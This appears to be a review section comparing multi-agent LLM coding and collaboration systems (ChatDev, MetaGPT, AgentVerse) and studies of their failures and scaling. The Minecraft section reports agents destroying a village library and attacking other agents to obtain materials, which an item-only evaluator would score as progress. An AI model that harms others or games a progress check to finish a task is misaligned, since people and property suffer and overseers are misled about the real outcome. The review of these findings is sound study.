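### Asking before answering

A model told to "fix the import error" can invent a library that does not exist. Qian and colleagues therefore have the assistant ask for details before it answers. A programmer agent, for example, might ask for the exact name of the module and the class it needs, and edit the code only after the instructor replies. This takes several rounds because the two agents deal with one problem at a time.

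CAMEL advised against letting the assistant ask questions, because this could lead the agents to swap roles. ChatDev has the agents swap roles deliberately, but only until the instructor has supplied the detail the assistant is missing.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) suggests that the problem is common. It sorts the failures of cooperating agents into 16 themes, most of which involve stating or assuming something without checking. For example, in 64 descriptions agents gave a partner wrong counts without confirming them, and in 48 they did not confirm where a maze's walls were. Four experts agreed only moderately on whether agents had established the facts properly, so the exact counts are uncertain.

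### ChatDev's scores

Qian and colleagues compared ChatDev with MetaGPT, another simulated software company, and GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes the program in one step. All three used GPT-3.5 and were given software requests from a new collection of 1,200, covering games, education, work and other areas.

| | GPT-Engineer | MetaGPT | ChatDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs without placeholders | 50.2% | 48.3% | 56.0% |
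| Programs that run | 35.8% | 41.5% | 88.0% |
| Similarity between request and code | 0.789 | 0.760 | 0.802 |
| Quality (the three figures multiplied) | 0.142 | 0.152 | 0.395 |
| Tokens per program | 7,183 | 29,279 | 22,949 |
| Seconds per program | 16 | 154 | 148 |

ChatDev's quality score is 2.6 times MetaGPT's, mostly because more than twice as many of its programs run. None of the measures test whether a program does what the user wanted. A Gomoku game that opened a window but never announced a winner could still count as complete and running. People who compared the programs chose ChatDev's over MetaGPT's in 88% of comparisons and over GPT-Engineer's in 90%.

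ChatDev used about three times as many tokens as the single agent, GPT-Engineer, which could therefore have made three attempts with slightly fewer tokens. If 35.8% of single attempts produce a program that runs, at least one of three independent attempts would do so in at most 74% of cases (1 − 0.642³), so extra attempts alone would probably not have raised GPT-Engineer's rate to 88%. A single agent that ran and corrected its own program would have been a fairer comparison, but the study did not include one.

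The researchers also stopped the chain early or removed parts of the design.

| Version of ChatDev | Without placeholders | Runs | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the first draft | 41.0% | 77.0% | 0.251 |
| Stops after completion | 62.5% | 74.0% | 0.369 |
| Stops after review | 57.5% | 81.0% | 0.372 |
| Full chain | 56.0% | 88.0% | 0.395 |
| No questions from the assistant | 47.0% | 84.0% | 0.309 |
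| No assigned roles | 54.0% | 58.0% | 0.221 |

Review and testing made more programs run, but the share without placeholders fell, perhaps because the programmer sometimes fixed an error by removing unfinished code. Removing the roles hurt the results most, partly because the role descriptions contain useful instructions. A programmer whose role included a preference for graphical interfaces wrote programs with windows, while one without a role wrote command-line programs. A single agent might benefit from the same instruction, so this test does not show how much of the gain required a team.

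Qian and colleagues recommend ChatDev for prototypes, not complex real-world software. Given a vague request for a Snake game, it produced only a basic version. When asked for an information management system, it sometimes wrote a program that returned fixed sample data instead of connecting to a database.

### MetaGPT's documents

MetaGPT's agents exchange documents instead of chatting. In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) compare free conversation to the telephone game, in which a message changes as people pass it on. They also wanted to avoid idle talk, such as an architect asking a product manager about lunch.

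Their product manager writes a requirements document in a set format. The architect uses it to list the files, design the data structures and define how the parts of the program connect. A project manager distributes the work, engineers write the code, and a quality engineer writes tests. Each agent places its documents in a shared pool, automatically receives those relevant to its role, and starts work only when it has all the documents it needs. For Gomoku, the engineer would receive a definition of the board and the function that checks for a winner, without having to extract them from a long discussion.

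Fixed documents make omissions easier to notice, but someone has to decide in advance what each document should contain. Qian and colleagues attribute ChatDev's better scores largely to its agents' freedom to propose and refine solutions in conversation, but MetaGPT's own evaluation ranks MetaGPT above ChatDev.

| | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev's evaluation: programs that run | 88.0% | 41.5% |
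| ChatDev's evaluation: lines of code | 144 | 153 |
| MetaGPT's evaluation: how well programs run, from 1 to 4 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| MetaGPT's evaluation: lines of code | 78 | 251 |
| MetaGPT's evaluation: manual corrections per program | 2.5 | 0.83 |

MetaGPT and ChatDev each did better in the evaluation run by its own team. MetaGPT's evaluation used only seven tasks, with results rated by people, while ChatDev's used many more tasks and simpler measures. The systems may also have changed between the two evaluations. These results do not show whether documents or conversations work better.

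Hong and colleagues also tested the effect of the roles on two tasks. An engineer working alone received the lowest rating, 1.0, and its programs needed ten manual corrections. With a product manager, an architect and a project manager, the rating rose to 4.0 and the corrections fell to 2.5, while the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. As in ChatDev, adding roles also added planning, which a single agent could do in separate steps.

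The evidence that running the code helps is clearer. MetaGPT's engineer agent writes tests, runs them and tries up to three times to fix any failures. This raised the share of solved problems by 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP, the programming benchmarks that Shinn and colleagues used for Reflexion.

### AgentVerse's changing teams

ChatDev and MetaGPT have the same staff for every project. AgentVerse chooses its team for each task and can change it along the way, in a loop of four stages:

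1. A recruiter, which is also a language model, writes descriptions of the experts the task needs.
2. The experts decide what to do. In a flat group, each makes a proposal and the program combines them. In a group with a leader, one agent makes a proposal and revises it until the others accept it or the rounds run out.
3. The agents carry out the decision, for example by running code or searching the web.
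4. An evaluator compares the result with the goal. If something is missing, its comments go back to the recruiter, which can choose a different team.

Chen and colleagues recommend the flat structure for giving advice and using tools, and a leader for mathematics and software, which require a single refined answer. When they asked for advice on building a hydrogen storage station in Ohio, a single agent suggested finding a good location. The group added that the builders should test whether the soil could keep the tanks stable.

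The experiments compared a single agent that reasoned step by step with two versions of AgentVerse. Both versions had a recruiter and an evaluator, but one used a single agent in the decision stage and the other used a group. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Test | Model | Step-by-step reasoning | Loop with one agent | Loop with a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | GPT-3.5 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 85.1 |
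| Conversation | GPT-4 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| Creative writing | GPT-3.5 | 76.6 | 93.6 | 92.3 |
| Creative writing | GPT-4 | 95.9 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Mathematics | GPT-3.5 | 80.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 95.2 |
| Logic puzzles | GPT-4 | 59.5 | 64.0 | 66.5 |
| HumanEval programs | GPT-3.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 75.6 |
| HumanEval programs | GPT-4 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 89.0 |

Much of the improvement comes from the loop rather than the group. On HumanEval with GPT-4, the loop with one agent raised the score by 3.7 percentage points, and using a group added another 1.8, or three of the 164 problems. With both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the group did worse than one agent in mathematics. About a tenth of the GPT-3.5 group's errors occurred because an agent with the right answer abandoned it after mistaken criticism from another agent. Chen and colleagues did not observe this with GPT-4.

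The group succeeded most clearly on ten tasks that required several tools. It completed nine, while a conventional single agent completed three and usually stopped before it had met all the requirements. In one task, the user asked for the rules of the 24-point number game, a program to solve it, and similar games. The agent assigned to find similar games did not do so, the evaluator pointed this out, and the group supplied one in the next round. A single agent with an evaluator might have recovered too, but the experiment did not include that version.

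AgentVerse also needs a model that follows formatting instructions reliably, because the recruiter must return a set number of experts in a fixed format. *MASLab* (2025), a comparison of many such systems, ran AgentVerse on an open model with 14 billion parameters. Formatting errors that left the team without a final answer caused 57% of its failures on a mathematics test and 53% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

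### Help, conformity and harm in *Minecraft*

Chen and colleagues also had two or three agents make items such as paper and bookshelves in *Minecraft*, the game that Project Sid later used for its villages. The agents discussed each round of work, and some of their behaviour resembled a human team's.

Alice and Bob needed three sugar canes to make paper. Alice suggested that she collect them while Bob waited, but Bob proposed that they both do it. When Alice had the canes and Bob had the crafting table, she offered to drop her canes on the ground for him. In another task, Alice and Bob finished their own work and offered to help Charlie, who was still looking for leather.

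At one point Charlie also started making things nobody needed. Alice and Bob criticised him, and he went back to collecting leather. Such conformity helps when the group is right, but in the mathematics test it led agents to abandon correct answers when criticised. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view about the probability of an event.

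Some agents took harmful shortcuts instead of gathering materials. One attacked other agents to get theirs, and another destroyed a village library, which contained the items needed to make a bookshelf. An evaluator that checked only whether the agents had the right items would count the destruction as progress. The paper gives examples of these behaviours but not their frequency, so it does not show whether a typical team was more likely to help or to harm.

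### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records of teams at work, from seven systems including ChatDev and MetaGPT. The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of tasks. In an earlier version of the study, ChatDev wrote a correct program for only 33.3% of the requests in a test called ProgramDev. This is compatible with the 88% in ChatDev's own evaluation, which used different requests and counted every program that ran. Together, the two results show that a program's ability to run is weak evidence that it is correct.

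Human experts read some of the records and developed a list of 14 kinds of failure, known as MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares from the earlier version, which drew on about 200 records:

| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 42% | An agent does not follow the task description |
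| Misalignment between agents | 37% | An agent ignores what another has told it |
| Checking the result | 21% | Nobody checks the output properly |

Failing to ask for clarification belongs to the middle category, and ChatDev's questions address this problem. A missing check can be hard to notice because each later step makes the result look more certain. In one forecast in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer*, the agents worked in sequence, and the last ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

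Better design can prevent some of these failures. Cemri and colleagues report that an improvement to ChatDev raised its success rate by 9.4%, though many tasks remained unsolved. The taxonomy does not measure how a single agent would have done. A single agent can also disregard the task description or repeat a step, so only the failures between agents clearly result from working in a team.

MAST is based on teams whose members share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that have private information and work for different people or organisations. Such a team can fail because an agent never finds out that another has the ability it needs, and MAST has no category for this failure. Some failures that are in MAST, such as losing a shared conversation history, do not occur in these teams because each agent keeps its own history.

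### Teams and single agents with equal resources

A team usually makes more calls to the language model than a single agent does, so it may do better simply because it uses more computation. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by giving single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

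The teams had four kinds of organisation. Independent agents worked separately before a program combined their results. A centralised team had a coordinator, a decentralised team's members talked directly to one another, and a hybrid team did both. The main results compare each team's score with that of a single agent:

relative change = (team's score − single agent's score) / single agent's score

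| Task | Organisation | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralised | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Decentralised | +9.2% |
| Planning in PlanCraft | All four | −39% to −70% |

These are relative changes, not percentage points. If a single agent solved 40% of the tasks, a gain of 80.8% would raise this to about 72%, and a loss of 70% would reduce it to 12%.

Financial analysis gained the most from teams of agents because they can examine different parts of a company's finances separately and then combine their findings. In PlanCraft, an agent must plan how to make an item in *Minecraft*, and each step changes the materials available for the next. If several agents split the plan, each has to keep track of what the others have done. AgentVerse's best examples of cooperation also came from *Minecraft*, but they involved gathering sugar canes and leather, which two agents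 can do at the same time.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks that required many tools, such as office work with 16. When four agents share a fixed token budget, each gets a quarter of it on average and uses some of that on messages, which may leave too little for a long series of tool calls. Messages also condense what the sender has seen, so details can be lost, whereas a single agent has the whole record.

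By the researchers' measure, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times in centralised teams, where a coordinator could catch errors before they reached the final answer. This supports a separate checking step like the one in AgentVerse, but it does not show that the checker needs a job title or a personality.

Adding agents usually stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. AgentVerse improved on HumanEval even though one agent already solved 87% of the problems, perhaps because these are short and separate, so agents can correct one another's answers. Kim and colleagues find the opposite pattern in tasks that require many steps in a changing environment, where an early mistake may affect everything that follows. Even on short problems, a fair comparison should include asking one model several times and choosing the most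 common answer. Earlier work cited by Kim and colleagues found that debates between agents did not reliably beat this method.

Their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance, so it predicts a team's exact score poorly. It is more useful for choosing how to organise the work, and identified the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing. Since the threshold depends on what a single agent can do, a task that benefits from a team today may not benefit from one with next year's language model.

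Larger teams also take more work to coordinate. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents developed web applications in teams of different sizes. Tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents and then rose, while the total kept growing. The experiment measured token use, not the quality of the applications, so eight is not necessarily the best team size.

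### What remains of ChatDev and CAMEL

The ChatDev design that Qian and colleagues evaluated has three phases and ends with testing. An early version had a fourth phase, in which agents wrote the user manual, according to *A Data-to-Product Multimodal Conceptual Framework to Achieve Automated Software Evolution* (2024).

Members of the ChatDev team then looked for alternatives to a fixed chain. Chen Qian and colleagues proposed that as a team grows, its performance rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Kim and colleagues note that other researchers found no such general pattern. In later work by Yufan Dang and colleagues, a central "puppeteer" directs the agents. Its gains came from small groups of agents that passed work back and forth, which is closer to a programmer and a tester revising code than to a whole company holding meetings.

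In their 2026 survey, Qi and colleagues still analyse teams by their roles, communication and coordination. They describe recent teams that divide the work into planning, carrying out the plan and checking the result. ChatDev and AgentVerse already included these functions, whether or not the agents had titles such as chief executive.

Communication has become more standardised. In their survey, Qi and colleagues point to two shared protocols, MCP, which connects agents to tools and data, and A2A, which connects agents to one another. The protocols serve a similar purpose to MetaGPT's document formats, but they also work between systems from different developers. A standard format makes messages easier to process, but Qi and colleagues warn that one agent's invented fact can still spread through the whole team.

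CAMEL's paired role-play also remains in use. In the documentation for its software library, CAMEL-AI recommends it for most conversations between agents and advises developers to define specific roles and watch for infinite loops. CAMEL's first agents got stuck in such loops in 2023, repeatedly thanking each other.
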